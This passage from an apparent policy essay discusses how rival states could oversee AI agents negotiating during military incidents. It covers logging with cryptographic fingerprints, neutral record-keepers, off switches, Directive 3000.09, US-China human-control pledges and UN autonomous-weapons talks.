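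Approval can also go out of date. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a commander who sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes before the launch. The tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the swarm hunts them one by one and breaks the laws of war, it is unclear whether the commander is responsible. A committee that approved a mandate months before an incident would be even further from the events.

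### Who keeps the log

A and B already have the messages they exchanged, so neither loses anything by sharing them. The sensor records are more sensitive. If A proves that its other drones had located the stray to within twenty metres, B learns how precisely A's drones can locate another drone.

Cryptography offers a partial answer. During the incident, A's system could add random filler to each log entry, compute a short digital fingerprint from the result, and send B the fingerprint. B could not work out the entry from it. If the reviewers later asked about second 4, A could disclose that one entry and its filler, and B could check them against the fingerprint. A match would prove that A had not altered the entry after sending the fingerprint, though A's system might have recorded something false to begin with.

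Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe two Soviet-designed missiles that looked identical from outside, though a treaty banned only one. Arms control inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. Fujimoto and Benz write that nobody has a comparable test for AI systems, because methods for interpreting a model's inner workings are not yet conclusive. But both sides can use their own instruments to measure positions, radar signals and jamming at the line, and reviewers can compare those measurements without examining either agent's inner workings.

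A neutral operator, such as a third state or an international body, could keep the messages and fingerprints. It could also record when each side's connection failed, which would help if each blamed the other for cutting the link. It would be less useful for judging whether the fault was real, because it would depend on the evidence A chose to provide. If it stored complete logs, intelligence services with an interest in A or B would try to break into its systems.

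Giving the operator power to stop either side's forces would be harder still. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs American agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. The memorandum does not mention neutral bodies, but a government with that policy would probably resist any off switch controlled by an outsider. It might accept an outside archive and write its own rule for stopping.

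### What governments have promised

Directive 3000.09 is the most detailed of the official commitments. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the intended time and area must end it or request further operator input. Agreements under the sample mandate similarly expire. The department also wants technology that its staff can audit.

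Many of the systems at the disputed line would fall outside the directive even if they were American. The directive excludes unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and autonomous systems that are not weapons. A's drones are unarmed, and an agent that only exchanges messages would probably not count as a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which selects targets and decides when to strike should count as part of a weapon system. That change would cover much of B's guard system but might still not cover a separate negotiating agent.

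The directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is also vague. According to Just Security, it has no agreed definition, and American diplomats described it in 2016 as deliberately flexible. On 5 June 2026, the White House ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. That deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version seems to be public, so the 2023 text remains the best guide.

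Congress may go further. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a committee's draft of the annual defence bill, which would require means of intervention or termination, fail-safes for manual control, and records of how a weapon selected its targets. It would also create a database of failures and near misses. These are most of the tools a supervised channel needs, but the draft is not law, and the proposed budget for the Pentagon office that would test the systems had been cut by two-thirds.

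The United States and China have made narrow or vague promises about human control. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That affirmation does not cover a radar lock, a jammer or a conventional missile battery.

After the Shenzhen talks in November 2026, Scott Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a pledge about major decisions and notes that neither side has explained how it would work. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the pledge. Read literally, Bessent's version would forbid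 B's system from launching interceptors at second 4. If the pledge covers only major decisions, it might allow the launch and most of what an agent would say over a channel.

The UN talks on autonomous weapons have been slower. A growing number of states and campaign groups want regulation or a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The UN's *New Agenda for Peace* called in 2023 for a binding treaty by 2026. A group of government experts in Geneva has since worked on a draft that calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and for limits on a weapon's targets, duration and area of operation. Just Security reported in mid-2026 that the main goals were still unmet, partly because states disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. The talks concern the use of force by weapons, so a treaty might constrain B's missile battery without covering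 bargaining between agents.

No public commitment therefore appears to authorise or forbid a negotiating channel, so A and B would have to write rules for it themselves. Unofficial meetings might help with a first draft. Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* describes one example, a dialogue between American and Chinese experts that Brookings and Tsinghua University have convened since 2019.

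### Does a safe mandate leave anything to negotiate?

A sceptic could argue that the second version of the drone incident didn't need negotiating agents, because both governments could have written the same result into their rules in peacetime. After a report of a fault, A would stop jamming and withdraw five kilometres, while B would return its radar to search and keep its interceptors twenty kilometres away. No agent would have any discretion for B to exploit. In any case, the agents were never allowed to negotiate the larger disputes over the line itself and the future of the patrols.

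Supporters of a menu can reply that a fixed rule sets one swap before anyone knows the circumstances. The rule would fail if B's interceptors had too little fuel to circle for twenty minutes. The agents could instead agree that the interceptors would land at once in return for a longer hold by A's drones. Even the short mandate leaves some room for this. A's three concessions make five possible offers, because its drones cannot both hold their positions and withdraw. If B has a similar list, the agents can choose among 25 packages, which officials could check in an hour.

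The value of this flexibility depends on how much real incidents differ, which the governments could learn from the logs over time. If the agents chose the same package in nine incidents out of ten, the governments could make that package a fixed rule and have the agents bargain only in the remaining incidents.
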